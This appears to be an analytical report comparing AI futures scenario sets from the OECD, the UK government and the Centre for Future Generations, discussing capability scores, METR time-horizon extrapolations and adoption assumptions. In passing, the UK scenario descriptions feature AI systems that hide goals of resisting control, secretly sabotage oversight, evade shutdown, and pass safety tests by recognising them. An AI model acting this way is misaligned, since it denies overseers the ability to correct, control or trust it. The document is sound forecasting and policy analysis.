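| Variant | Main scenario | Scores that change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI as a Narrow Tool | Stalls | Problem solving rises to 3 |
| Simple AI Agents | Stalls | Metacognition rises to 3 |
| Simple Robots | Slows | Physical manipulation and robotic intelligence rise to 3 |
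| Socially-Limited AI | Slows | Social interaction falls to 2 |
| Forgetful AI | Continues | Social interaction falls to 2; problem solving and knowledge fall to 3 |
| Digital-Only AI | Continues | Vision falls to 3; physical manipulation and robotic intelligence fall to 2 |
| AGI | Accelerates | Physical manipulation and robotic intelligence rise to 5 |
| Superintelligence | Accelerates | The two physical scores rise to 5 and all others exceed 5 |

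AI as a Narrow Tool resembles the "mediocre futures" that a member of the expert group suggested in 2024. Developers succeed in training models for particular kinds of problem, such as proving theorems or supporting medical diagnoses, but the skills don't transfer to other problems, and the models can't combine tasks to reach a larger goal. Forgetful AI is the most fully worked out scenario. Its systems are creative and good at checking their own reasoning, but they can't retain what they learn on the job. This also limits other abilities, such as keeping up a relationship, which requires remembering the other person.

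The variants make the set only somewhat less linear. Seven of the eight still fit between two main scenarios or above the highest one. AI as a Narrow Tool, for instance, is at least as advanced as Progress Stalls in every ability and no more advanced than Progress Slows in any. The exception is Forgetful AI, which is ahead of Progress Slows in five abilities and behind it in social interaction. A reader can't rank those two without deciding which abilities matter more.

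Comparing one variant with another is more useful. Digital-Only AI is better than Simple Robots at problem solving, creativity, metacognition and learning, but worse at both physical abilities, so neither is simply more advanced. A labour ministry would worry first about office workers under Digital-Only AI and about warehouse staff under Simple Robots. The OECD could have answered its critics much better if it had built its main set of scenarios from pairs like this one.

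The deviations are also small. Outside Superintelligence, no score differs from its main scenario by more than one level, so there is no future in which AI solves problems as well as people do while its metacognition stays at 2. Each variant has a short description and a row of scores, without the arguments for and against that accompany the main scenarios. All eight describe mid-2030, so they don't show the order in which abilities arrive. No indicator measures how well a system resists manipulation, one of Toner's sources of unevenness.

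Unevenness within a single ability is even harder to show. The OECD notes that AI excels at storing and retrieving information but largely lacks continual learning, and the same indicator covers both. AI reaches a level only if it reliably shows all aspects of the ability up to that level, so its weakest aspect limits the score, and the score doesn't reflect its strength in retrieval.

### Policy, investment and public opinion as causes

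Critics in the expert group had also wanted the scenarios to include policy, economics and social attitudes. The OECD mentions these factors when it explains how each scenario might come about. Progress Stalls could happen because of a technical limit, or "if investment in AI decreases drastically", if public caution holds back development, or if policy does so, deliberately or by accident. The OECD adds that a technical limit could coincide with high investment and broad public acceptance. The other three scenarios have similar passages, though in the faster ones the same factors can speed progress up. In Progress Accelerates, supportive policy and rapid adoption may be driving AI forward, or AI may be advancing despite growing public opposition.

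The OECD therefore neither fixes nor varies these factors, so each scenario covers worlds that have the same capability in 2030 but may have opposite politics.

This matters to anyone who has to act on a scenario. Suppose an energy regulator must decide in 2027 whether to approve power lines for new data centres. The regulator knows from the OECD that data centres may account for 20 percent of the growth in electricity demand in advanced economies up to 2030, and wants to know what would happen in the Progress Stalls scenario. Three different causes of the stall would give the same capability scores but different demand for power. If investors have pulled out, the lines may stand idle. If researchers have reached a technical limit but people keep using the models they have, the data centres will still need the power. If the government has stopped companies from training larger models, demand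 depends on how long the ban lasts and whether it also covers using existing models.

The cause of a plateau also affects what happens after 2030. A technical limit may take decades to overcome, whereas a government can lift a ban quickly. According to the OECD, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. If that had continued throughout a three-year ban, the same computers would be about 23 times as effective when it ended, and progress could resume with a jump. The figure is probably too high, because researchers may find fewer improvements when they can't train large models. Even so, a government that had planned for a lasting plateau would be badly prepared for the jump.

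A ministry also cannot use the scenarios to find out what its own rules would achieve, because the capability level in each scenario already includes the rules' effect on AI progress. This would be true of a licensing law, for example.

For some decisions, the cause makes little difference. An examination board that knows whether AI can write a good history essay can set its rules without knowing why the technology stopped there. Leaving the causes open also let the OECD's experts agree on four levels of capability without first agreeing on the politics. Still, the OECD treats technical causes as the normal case. It explains a stall by first describing the technical limits in detail, then mentions policy, investment and public caution in one sentence near the end.

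### The extrapolation from task lengths

Besides the nine scores, each scenario estimates how long a task AI could complete in 2030. The estimates use the time horizon, a measure that the evaluation organisation METR developed. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A model with a four-hour horizon may finish a four-hour task in minutes, but it will fail at many tasks of that length.

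In Annex D of its paper, the OECD extrapolates the software horizon from the 137 minutes that OpenAI's GPT-5 achieved, with an initial doubling time of seven months. (One passage gives 217 minutes, probably a misprint of 2 hours 17 minutes, but the scenarios fit only the lower figure.) In Progress Stalls, the horizon doubles once more and stops. In Progress Slows, each doubling takes 30 percent longer than the one before. In Progress Continues, the horizon keeps doubling every seven months, and in Progress Accelerates, each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before.

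Counting from October 2025 to June 2030 reproduces the published software figures. In Progress Continues, those 56 months contain eight seven-month doublings, which raise 137 minutes to 137 × 2⁸, or 35,072 minutes. When each doubling takes *r* times as long as the last, *n* doublings take 7(*rⁿ* − 1)/(*r* − 1) months. If *r* is 1.3, about 4.7 doublings fit in the 56 months, giving 58 hours. The last column below gives the results for November 2026 under the same rules.

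| Scenario | OECD's figure for mid-2030 | Hours of human work | Hours in November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stalls | 4 hours | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Slows | 2 days | 58 | 7.4 |
| Continues | 24 days | 585 | 8.3 |
| Accelerates | More than 1 month | More than 730 | 8.8 |

The days in the OECD's figures are 24 hours long. In the Progress Stalls scenario, the starting value of 741 minutes for science questions doubles to 24.7 hours, which the OECD lists as one day. But time horizons measure human work, and people don't work around the clock. The 24 days for software are 585 hours, or 73 eight-hour working days. An employer who reads that AI can do "roughly a month" of work will probably imagine about 170 hours, less than a third of the number of hours in the calculation.

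In Progress Accelerates, each doubling of task length takes 10 percent less time than the last: 7 months, then 6.3, then 5.7, and so on. This infinite series adds up to only 70 months. Taken literally, this means AI could complete tasks of unlimited length by August 2031. The OECD stops the calculation at one-month tasks, beyond which it doubts that the measure is useful, and calls the 10 percent figure "relatively arbitrary". It estimates that 30 percent would bring this scenario forward to 2027, and 3 percent would delay it to 2034.

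### Testing the figures against 2026

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Twenty-seven hours is almost six times the level that the OECD's stall scenario assumes will hold until 2030, and three times what the Progress Accelerates rule gives for November 2026. Starting the count in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, raises the rule's value only to about 11 hours.

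However, the two sets of figures come from different tasks. The OECD used METR's original task set, in which most tasks took people eight hours or less, as METR (2026) noted in a February progress report. That set could not have measured a 27-hour horizon well. METR revised it in January 2026 and added much longer and harder tasks for November. A model can have different horizons on different task sets, so the ratio of 27 to 4.6 is not an exact measure of progress.

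Earlier results show that the change of tasks doesn't explain the whole difference. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview from early January, cites a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. This was already above the limit in Progress Stalls a month before the OECD published that scenario. Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives about 12 hours for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is very wide because METR's tasks had become too easy for the best models. Even so, its lower bound is above the Progress Accelerates path, which gives less than 4 hours for March 2026.

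Some of the gap comes from an old starting point. If the seven-month rule starts from Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, it gives about 16 hours a year later instead of 8.3. The faster doubling could account for much of the rest. The OECD used the long-run rate, as did METR (2026) for its own long-run trend in January, although by then forecasters were debating whether progress had sped up. Cotra allowed for a speed-up in a forecast that month, with a median of 24 hours for the end of 2026. By March Cotra thought that median was much too low, but it was close to what METR reported in November.

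The OECD's figure for software in Progress Stalls is wrong, but a plateau is still possible. The OECD notes that AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then stop. A plateau that began in November 2026 would leave software horizons at around 27 hours, and governments would need to plan for much more capable systems than those in the published scenario.

The world may not have moved beyond Progress Accelerates in any broader sense. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. METR's November tests also included work that requires judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and considered none of the results useful. The models also did worse than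 people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes further and argues that the time horizon misleads even for technical work. Using internal data from OpenAI and Google, Naam finds that estimates based on METR's chart, at an 80 percent success rate, are 33 times the horizon on real tasks at OpenAI and 41 times the horizon on real tasks at Google. This is a strong reason not to read 27 hours as a description of what AI can do unsupervised in an office. It doesn't make the OECD's software figures any more accurate, because they were extrapolated from METR's measure and should be tested against METR's later results.

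The mechanism behind Progress Accelerates has better support. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's central estimate was that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also concluded that AI's contribution probably explained most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning.

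By November 2026, AI was ahead of all four scenarios on METR's software measure but still weak at some kinds of judgement. None of the main scenarios contains that combination, because in each of them fast progress in one ability implies fast progress in the others. AI as a Narrow Tool is the closest in kind, but it belongs to Progress Stalls, where a reader interested in very rapid software progress would be unlikely to look.

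### What followed the report

The OECD says its scenarios informed the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, among other works. The OECD doesn't appear to have published the second round that participants proposed in March 2025. It had separately planned to update the nine indicators in early 2026 and to study which abilities might be close to a breakthrough.

A team starting the second round now would first have to revise the capability scenarios from the first round. If it added weak regulation or slow adoption to Progress Stalls as published, it would be examining how society copes with software agents much less capable than those already on sale. Staged scoping works only if the capability scenarios stay usable until the later work begins, and the parts of these scenarios about software were out of date before publication.

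## The UK government's AI 2030 scenarios and the link from capability to adoption

Unlike the OECD's scenarios, GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) included adoption, safety and geopolitics from the start instead of leaving them for a later round. Officials wrote the scenarios quickly in 2023 to inform the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted that November, and the government published them in April 2025. A revised set followed in June 2026. It focuses on what people would still do better than AI in 2030 rather than on the performance of particular models, which dates quickly.

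### From 27 uncertainties to five scenarios

More than 70 experts from industry, academia and government contributed to the 2023 set. The team started with 27 uncertainties, including the supply of computing power, public opinion and the level of global conflict. It grouped them into five critical uncertainties: capability, access to AI systems, safety, use, and geopolitics.

The team also listed developments it considered fairly certain and assumed them, to some extent, in every scenario. It expected frontier models to keep improving for the next few years, a few companies to stay at or near the frontier, and AI to worsen existing harms such as disinformation. These developments resemble Wack's predetermined elements, but they were expectations, whereas the flood in Wack's example was already moving downriver.

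For each critical uncertainty, the team described two extreme outcomes for 2030. The extremes for capability were gradual improvement in systems that still wait for instructions, and an early form of AGI that sets its own goals. For access, they were control by large technology companies, and a more open market with many start-ups and open-source developers. Two outcomes for each of five variables make 32 combinations. GO-Science called the restriction to two outcomes unrealistic but needed it to keep the number of combinations manageable.

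The team then used a form of morphological analysis to remove combinations that seemed particularly implausible or incoherent. This left thirteen, and experts voted to help choose a diverse and interesting final five. Choosing for diversity is sensible for broadening officials' thinking, but it makes the scenarios harder to compare, because voters who want diversity will tend to pick scenarios that differ in many ways at once.

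Most of the reduction came from grouping the 27 variables into five, before anyone voted. With two values each, 27 variables would have made 134,217,728 combinations, while five made 32. But everything in a group then has to move together. At the high end of the 2023 scale for use, people relied on AI every day, businesses and government asked for the public's views, and the public felt positive about the technology. The low end was the opposite in every respect. The scale therefore had no place for heavy use by a resentful public, yet one of the five scenarios, AI Disrupts the Workforce, described roughly that. Companies automated work across the economy, and people protested. The scenario scored 3 out of 5 for use, which the 2026 team raised to 5.

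### Why job losses became a separate variable

The 2023 team had treated job losses as part of AI use. After comments from peer reviewers, the 2026 team made labour displacement a separate critical uncertainty, to distinguish how widely people use AI from how it affects their jobs. The revised set has six critical uncertainties.

The same level of AI adoption can easily lead to different levels of job displacement. Suppose two law firms give the same AI system to all their solicitors. One takes on more clients and keeps all its staff, while the other keeps the same clients and dismisses half its staff. An author who used a single variable for adoption and displacement would have to assume that job losses follow from use.

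According to the UK government, AI's effect on employment depends partly on whether it replaces a worker's tasks or helps with them. In one set of data on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, 79 percent of conversations involved automation and 21 percent involved helping a person do the work. Managers and government officials, whose jobs require more judgement, are more likely to get help than to lose their jobs. Employment also depends on demand. If AI makes a service cheaper, customers may buy so much more of it that employment doesn't fall, but if many people lose their wages, they will buy less of everything.

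Safety also affects jobs. The 2026 team judged that more secure systems would probably displace more workers, because employers would give the systems more autonomy and assign fewer people to supervise them.

### Leaving the UK government out

Neither set includes new UK government policy to shape the future of AI, so that departments can test their own ideas against the scenarios. GO-Science describes the scenarios as "policy off".

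Officials could use Transformation Economy, a 2026 scenario in which only half of the workers displaced by AI find new jobs, to test whether a national retraining scheme would help. They would add the scheme to the scenario and estimate how many more people would find work. If the scenario already included such a scheme, the figure of one half would reflect its effect, and officials would be testing a second scheme on top of the first. It is harder to isolate a policy's effect in the OECD's scenarios, because their capability levels already include the effects of policy.

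The rule also makes the scenarios gloomier. Most of the experts consulted in 2023 thought governments would have to act to control the risks and secure the benefits, so a future without government action was bound to be difficult. The 2023 team left out any largely favourable scenario and described a positive future separately. The 2026 team added Augmented Growth, in which living standards rise and AI is mostly secure, for balance.

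The scenarios assume that the government does nothing before 2030, which GO-Science accepts is implausible. This assumption matters little for variables that Britain barely influences, such as the capability of American models, but it matters more for variables that depend on how the government responds. In Transformation Economy, unemployment reaches recession levels, there are large protests, and AI is the decisive political issue. A real government would probably restrict some uses of AI or pay firms to keep their staff, and either step would change adoption and displacement. The UK government says that public trust could be one of the most important influences on adoption, particularly if it leads to significant intervention. Because all five scenarios exclude intervention, they omit what could be one of the strongest limits on adoption. They also omit policies that might speed it up,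 such as subsidising AI or buying it for schools.

The distortion up to 2030 is limited because the large job losses in Transformation Economy begin only in 2029, and a government could easily take more than a year to pass a law in response. Each scenario's outlook to 2040 is less convincing, because a government is much less likely to go another decade without responding at all.

The scenarios still include some action by the UK government. In Augmented Growth, the Five Eyes countries, an intelligence alliance that includes the UK, have agreed on safety standards for the most capable systems, and AI has transformed public services, including healthcare. The government would have to agree to the standards and pay for many of the services. Other governments act freely throughout the set. In Take-Off, for example, the leading American companies have become a public-private partnership and China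 has nationalised its AI sector. Like climate scenarios without new climate policy, the UK scenarios are better suited to measuring the effect of a policy than to showing what will probably happen.

### Five scenarios and six scores

The 2026 team scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on all six variables:

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
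| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high score is good news for security and bad news for displacement. For distribution, a high score means that many companies and countries compete at the frontier and that anyone can afford the best systems. (An annex gives Slow Burn a 2 for access, but the scenario itself has a 3.)

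The scores cover only the range the authors thought plausible for 2030. A capability score of 1 still means systems substantially better than those of mid-2026. In both scenarios with that score, progress slows only after 2028, and by 2030 AI writes nearly all code. So none of the scenarios resembles the OECD's Progress Stalls, and a department that wants to prepare for an immediate plateau would have to write its own scenario.

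Slow Burn and Open Frontier have the same capability score and very similar descriptions of what AI can do, but progress slows for different reasons. In Slow Burn, developers run short of computing power and good data and reach the limits of current designs. In Open Frontier, geopolitical conflict disrupts the supply of chips. Models that anyone can download have nearly caught up with the best private ones in this scenario, so businesses can adapt them cheaply, and adoption scores 3, compared with 1 in Slow Burn. Criminals can also adapt these models and easily remove their safeguards, which helps explain why security scores 2, compared with 4 in Slow Burn. Operators occasionally lose all control of a system, which then gathers resources and evades attempts to shut it down.

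These two societies would look alike if the scenarios were linear in the critics' second sense, with capability determining social effects. The two scenarios at capability level 3 differ even more. Augmented Growth has an economic boom with stable unemployment. Transformation Economy has more adoption but lower growth, because people who have lost their jobs spend less and most of the profits go to AI companies overseas. The UK scenarios avoid this kind of linearity much better than a set with only one scenario per capability level could.

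The scenarios are hard to compare, however, because any two of the five differ in at least five of the six variables. Comparing Slow Burn with Open Frontier shows that something besides capability matters, but not what it is. Open Frontier has downloadable models, but it also has more international tension, and hostile states launch many of its cyberattacks. A minister therefore can't tell from the two scenarios how much restricting the models would reduce the attacks. Another scenario, with Open Frontier's models and Slow Burn's calmer diplomacy, would have helped to separate the effects of the models from those of international tension.

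### What Take-Off cannot separate

Take-Off is the only scenario with the highest capability score and the only one with the lowest security score. It has an arms race as tense as the Cold War. During training, the leading AI system accidentally acquires goals of resisting human control and gaining influence. It hides these goals well, and people who worry about the system lose the argument because their country is afraid of falling behind. By 2030 the system controls critical infrastructure and secretly sabotages work that might limit its autonomy.

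A reader could draw at least three policies from this story. If very high capability is the source of the danger, governments should slow development down. If the danger comes from being unable to reliably give a system the goals its makers intended, they should fund research on that problem. If the race is to blame, they need diplomacy. The causes seem to interact in the narrative, since the system gains so much power partly because the race leads officials to ignore the warnings. But a reader can't check this, because no scenario in the set has an equally capable system without a race, and none has one with good security.

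The experts who helped with the 2023 set thought high capability fitted best with corporate control, weaker safety and low global cooperation. They argued that safety work tends to lag behind capability and that very powerful systems could start an arms race. But other combinations are also plausible, and the 2023 set included one. In Advanced AI on a Knife Edge, a company releases a system that it calls AGI, and the system passes all the agreed safety checks. Evaluators can't tell whether it is safe or behaves well because it recognises the tests. That scenario scored 4 for safety, while Unpredictable Advanced AI, which also has highly capable AI, scored 1.

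The 2026 team merged these two scenarios into Take-Off because they overlapped. The team lowered the Knife Edge scenario's safety score from 4 to 1 and its cooperation score from 2 to 1. Unlike the new set, the old pair let officials compare highly capable AI at two levels of safety, though the comparison wasn't clean because one scenario involved a private system and the other involved open-source ones.

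The merger also removed a useful doubt about whether the system is deceptive, because readers of Take-Off learn in the first paragraph that it is deceiving everyone. Readers of the Knife Edge scenario are left unsure, just as officials in 2030 may be if they have to decide what to do with a system that has passed every test but still worries the people who tested it.

### The assumption that capability drives adoption

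The UK government says its scenarios generally assume that higher capability will lead to higher adoption, because more reliable systems have more uses and people trust them more. In the table, the adoption scores are 1 and 3 at the lowest capability level (1), 4 and 5 at the middle level, and 4 at the highest. Adoption can differ between scenarios with the same capability, but every scenario with capability above 1 has more adoption than either scenario at 1.

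The assumption is even clearer in the economic annex, where adoption is slow only in scenarios with relatively weak AI. The annex compares the speed of adoption with that of earlier technologies. Firms in Slow Burn adopt AI about as fast as they adopted electricity in the early twentieth century. Adoption matches the pace of the internet in the early 2000s in Open Frontier, and of smartphones in the 2010s in Augmented Growth. In Transformation Economy and Take-Off, adoption is faster than for any earlier technology.

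The experts who worked on the 2023 set had not emphasised this link. They thought high use went best with corporate control (because large firms are good at selling technology to a mass market), greater safety and more global cooperation. They listed only the strongest connections, so leaving out capability doesn't mean they rejected the link. But their other judgements suggest that a sudden advance in capability could also reduce use, if safety doesn't keep up and people avoid systems they consider unsafe. In Take-Off, the race, economic pressure and the system's success in hiding its faults prevent this.

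### Capability, deployment and transformation

Sarma and colleagues separate three stages that help show what the UK assumption leaves out. Capability in the UK scenarios corresponds to the first stage, when a system with a certain ability exists, probably inside the company that built it. Outsiders may not know about the system, and even good tests may not prove that it has the ability. Adoption corresponds to the second stage, deployment, and labour displacement is one part of the third, societal transformation.

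People who don't distinguish capability from adoption can seem to disagree when their forecasts are compatible. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that could outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Part of that 69-year gap may reflect the time needed for deployment, but the gap is a poor estimate of that delay because the answers also depended on how the questions were worded.

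The stages call for different responses too. A schools ministry can often wait for the job market to change before it rewrites the curriculum, but a security agency can't wait for wide deployment, because a few people with a dangerous system can do a lot of damage. The stages may also come out of order. In Take-Off, the US government has sole access to the leading systems for several months before its closest allies get limited access, and the public waits several months more. These systems could change the military balance before any ordinary business had used them.

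The slow gains from electrification are compatible with ChatGPT's rapid uptake because they involve different gaps. Electricity took two to four decades to get from initial adoption to its economic effect, while ChatGPT's two months run from its launch to its use. AI could follow both patterns, with people trying a new system within weeks but taking twenty years to reorganise their work around it.

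Recent data fit that combination fairly well. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users by October 2025, and the UK government calculates that ChatGPT's user base grew more than four times as fast as mobile phone subscriptions did after they passed 100 million. Yet only around one firm in four was using AI in 2026, and fewer than a third of employees in those firms used it. Workers have become faster at some tasks, by up to 56 percent in one case, but it is still uncertain whether whole firms or economies will see similar gains.

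### What sets the pace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that the speed of human and organisational change limits how fast AI can affect the economy. For example, many factory owners first adopted electricity by replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor, and gained little. The larger gains came only after they put small motors on individual machines, rearranged the building around the flow of work and changed what their staff did. If AI is similar, a hospital with an excellent diagnostic system will still need new procedures and training, and will have to settle who is liable for a mistake.

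It would then make little sense to limit adoption as slow as electrification's to the scenario with the weakest AI, since factories were slow to benefit from electricity even though the motors worked. Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) take this position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think human and organisational change will matter more for the pace of its effects. On the UK scales, their view suggests a future with high capability and fairly low adoption.

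Unlike an electric motor, however, an AI system might be able to redesign the workplace where it is used. Sarma and colleagues raise the possibility that sufficiently capable systems will speed up their own deployment. Such a system could write software to connect itself to a company's old databases, learn unwritten procedures, and train the staff. It might also require less reorganisation. The Take-Off scenario includes "drop-in remote workers", AI systems that can take over jobs done on a computer. Cloud services can deliver them almost instantly, without new buildings or wiring.

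How much this helps depends on what is holding adoption back. If a company lacks people with the skills to install AI, better AI can do some of that work. If customers, courts or regulators are unwilling to let AI make a decision, a more capable system may not change their minds. The UK government cites a study in which 90 percent of people preferred advice they believed came from a human expert, even when AI advice was rated more highly. In another study, people would accept self-driving cars only if they were significantly safer than cars with human drivers.

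Competition could get around some of this reluctance. If AI does a job much more cheaply than a person, a new firm built around it can undercut an old one, so adoption can rise even if the old firm doesn't change. This happens in the faster UK scenarios, where some firms also accept legal risks to adopt early. It could happen quickly in software or bookkeeping. It is less likely in hospitals and courts, since a start-up can't, for example, set up a competing court.

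The UK report lists the other conditions that its high-adoption scenarios depend on. Investment in chips has to keep growing, regulation and public backlash must not get in the way, and Britain has to keep its access to foreign models. Organisations and their employees also have to change their behaviour enough for adoption to succeed. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this last change can happen quickly, but the scenarios simply assume it.

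The assumption is a reasonable default, because people use reliable tools more than unreliable ones and no organisation can adopt a capability that doesn't exist yet. But the evidence for rapid adoption comes mostly from individuals trying a chatbot, while the displacement scores depend on firms handing whole jobs over to AI. The set needs at least one scenario in which capability rises quickly and firms are slow to use it. The AI 2030 Scenarios report lists this possibility among its limitations, noting that restricted access or organisational, legal and cultural barriers could slow adoption and that this could mean fewer job losses, but it includes no such scenario.

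### How the gap affected the health department

The omission matters when a department selects from the scenarios. The Department of Health and Social Care took high AI capability as given because it wanted to know how the health system would use and govern advanced AI. It chose Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, extended each further into the future, and examined the effects on patients, staff and equality. Officials then interviewed clinicians, regulators and AI specialists to test whether the results were credible. In effect, the department scoped the scenarios a second time by adding the detail of one sector to a general set.

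The department didn't really hold capability fixed, since its three scenarios score 3, 3 and 5 on that variable. By dropping the two scenarios with slow progress, it also dropped every scenario with an adoption score below 4. The department redefined adoption as how deeply AI is integrated into the health system and whether this leaves the UK dependent on outside suppliers, so officials may have discussed slower adoption even though none of the scenarios they started from included it.

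Advanced AI could still harm hospitals that are slow to adopt it, because criminals can use a new model without the organisational changes a health service has to make first. In 2030, a hospital might still be running old software while its managers work through procurement and safety approvals, and it could face attacks planned with far better AI than its own staff have.

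## The Centre for Future Generations' scenarios: cutting 25 variables to a usable set

For *Advanced AI: Possible Futures* (2025), CFG began with 25 variables and deleted most of them, whereas the UK team merged its 27 uncertainties into five. CFG worked on the scenarios from August 2024 to April 2025. It wanted to help policymakers think about open models, safety and US-China rivalry as well as capability. To make such varied scenarios easier to compare, it also estimated two technical measures for each one.

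### The test of causal independence

The first list contained variables that could change a major decision, such as where to invest billions or whether to sign an AI treaty. Staff then applied a second test, which CFG calls causal independence. They dropped a variable as "upstream" if it mattered mainly by influencing other variables, and as "downstream" if it mainly followed from them. Nine remained, each of which is either true or false in a given scenario:

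| Variable | What has to be true |
| --- | --- |
| Economically useful agents | AI reliably performs common office tasks of more than five steps |
| Automated AI research | AI can speed up the whole of AI research and development at least threefold |
| Guardrails against misuse | Safeguards on closed models and biological design tools prevent large-scale misuse |
| Scalable alignment | A known method keeps AI to its developer's goals even when people can't judge its work |
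| Narrow US lead | The best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one |
| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors |
| Powerful open-weight models | Anyone can download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ operations |
| Escalating US–China rivalry | Both governments have launched big projects to win a decisive advantage |
| Multilateral safety agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, have agreed binding limits on advanced AI |

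Public backlash was one of the upstream variables. CFG defined it as more than 70 percent of American, European and Chinese citizens wanting to shut down AI progress completely, and expected it to matter by slowing development and making a treaty more likely. Staff dropped a Chinese invasion or blockade of Taiwan for a similar reason, because it would cut the supply of AI chips and could set off an arms race. Job losses and rapid uptake of AI were downstream. CFG thought unemployment depended largely on how autonomously AI systems can work, whereas the UK team eventually made it a separate variable. The published tables name only 22 of the 25 variables, so readers can't check why the other three were dropped.

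The test is sensible in principle, because varying two variables that always move together doubles the number of combinations without adding a new future. But dropping an upstream variable *U* is harmless only under a strict condition, P(*Y* | *C*, *U*) = P(*Y* | *C*), where *C* is the values of the nine variables and *Y* is the outcome a planner cares about. This means that once the nine values are known, knowing *U* doesn't help predict the outcome. A recession might roughly meet this condition if its only effect was to leave AI developers short of money. An invasion of Taiwan doesn't meet it, because a foreign ministry would then face a very different world even if all nine variables stayed the same.

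A variable is downstream only if the nine values determine it. They don't determine unemployment, which can differ between two countries with the same AI systems.

### Causes that run both ways

Labelling variables as upstream or downstream also assumes that causes run in one direction. In its background material, CFG describes public backlash as a reaction to AI, citing the Hollywood writers' strike, and also expects public opinion to become a central driver of AI policy. Combined with the reasons for dropping variables, these claims form a loop in which useful agents cause job losses, job losses feed a backlash, the backlash makes a treaty more likely, and the treaty restricts the agents. Job loss is labelled downstream and backlash upstream, even though job loss comes before backlash in this loop.

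A Chinese invasion of Taiwan is a similar case. CFG suggests that if China invaded to control chip production, it would probably do so as a last resort, out of fear of falling behind in AI. The American lead, one of the nine variables, would then be among the causes of the invasion.

The nine variables influence each other too. One reason CFG gives for keeping guardrails is that misuse could affect the chance of an arms race or a treaty, yet it dropped backlash for much the same reason. It also expects powerful open-weight models to make misuse far more likely and a decisive lead harder. The variables are distinct enough to be useful, but the test didn't separate causes from effects, and a different team could easily have kept backlash and dropped guardrails.

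Dating events removes much of the difficulty, because a backlash in 2027 can result from job losses in 2026 and lead to a treaty in 2028, and no one has to decide whether backlash in general is a cause or an effect. CFG wrote its scenarios year by year, and several of the dropped variables returned as events. China invades Taiwan in the Hot War ending. In Plateau, from CFG's *The future of AI*, AI is held back by a shortage of good training data and a lack of investment, which were both on the upstream list. In one of Plateau's endings, criminals misuse an open model, the public turns against the whole AI industry, and governments pass new laws.

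The test therefore excluded these variables from the combinations, but they still appear in the stories. Readers never see the same wave of misuse with both an angry public and a calm one, so they can't judge how much of the new legislation depends on the anger.

Another option is to keep all the variables and draw the connections between them. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, by Clarke and colleagues, maps how 26 variables affect the chance of an existential catastrophe, either directly or through each other. Convergence Analysis likes that an analyst can represent a policy as a change to one variable. But it considers the method fragile, because it depends on getting a lot of work right at the start and a simple diagram probably can't capture such complex effects.

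### Four rules for removing combinations

Nine true-or-false variables make 512 combinations. CFG looked for pairs and triplets of values that it could exclude, and published four rules:

| Combination removed | Reason |
| --- | --- |
| No automated AI research, and alignment unsolved | Misalignment is a smaller concern when AI is less capable |
| No automated AI research, and escalating US–China rivalry | Governments probably wouldn't race without very rapid gains |
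| A clear front-runner, a narrow US lead, and no multilateral agreement | The two leads contradict each other |
| Powerful open-weight models, and no large-scale misuse | Scenarios with misuse are more relevant to policy |

Together, these rules leave 210 combinations. The third rule rests on logic and the second on a judgement about how governments behave, two of the grounds Ritchey lists for ruling out a pair. The first and fourth remove futures that could happen but that CFG considered less useful to think about. Without those two rules, 336 combinations would remain, so 126 were removed for relevance alone.

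Taken literally, the first rule keeps only the slow-progress scenarios in which researchers have solved alignment. That excludes the world of 2025, when nobody had a reliable method for aligning very capable systems and AI couldn't yet triple the speed of research. CFG presumably meant to stop varying alignment in slow-progress scenarios, which is a reasonable way to save space.

The second rule is doubtful for a different reason. Governments can race towards a capability that nobody has yet, because they act on what they expect. CFG notes that AI had already become a core geopolitical priority by 2025 and that some Americans were calling for an AI Manhattan Project. In Plateau, talk of an arms race fades as progress slows. The rule excludes a future that a defence ministry would surely want to consider, in which both governments spend heavily on Manhattan-style AI projects, the technology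 stalls, and each still suspects the other of hiding a breakthrough.

### How selecting for relevance tilts a set towards danger

CFG acknowledges that its fourth rule excludes a plausible case: powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse. It left this case out because misuse matters more for planning and because it wanted a manageable number of scenarios. This is the right choice for some readers, such as a cyber-defence agency, which rehearses attacks and would learn little from a scenario without them.

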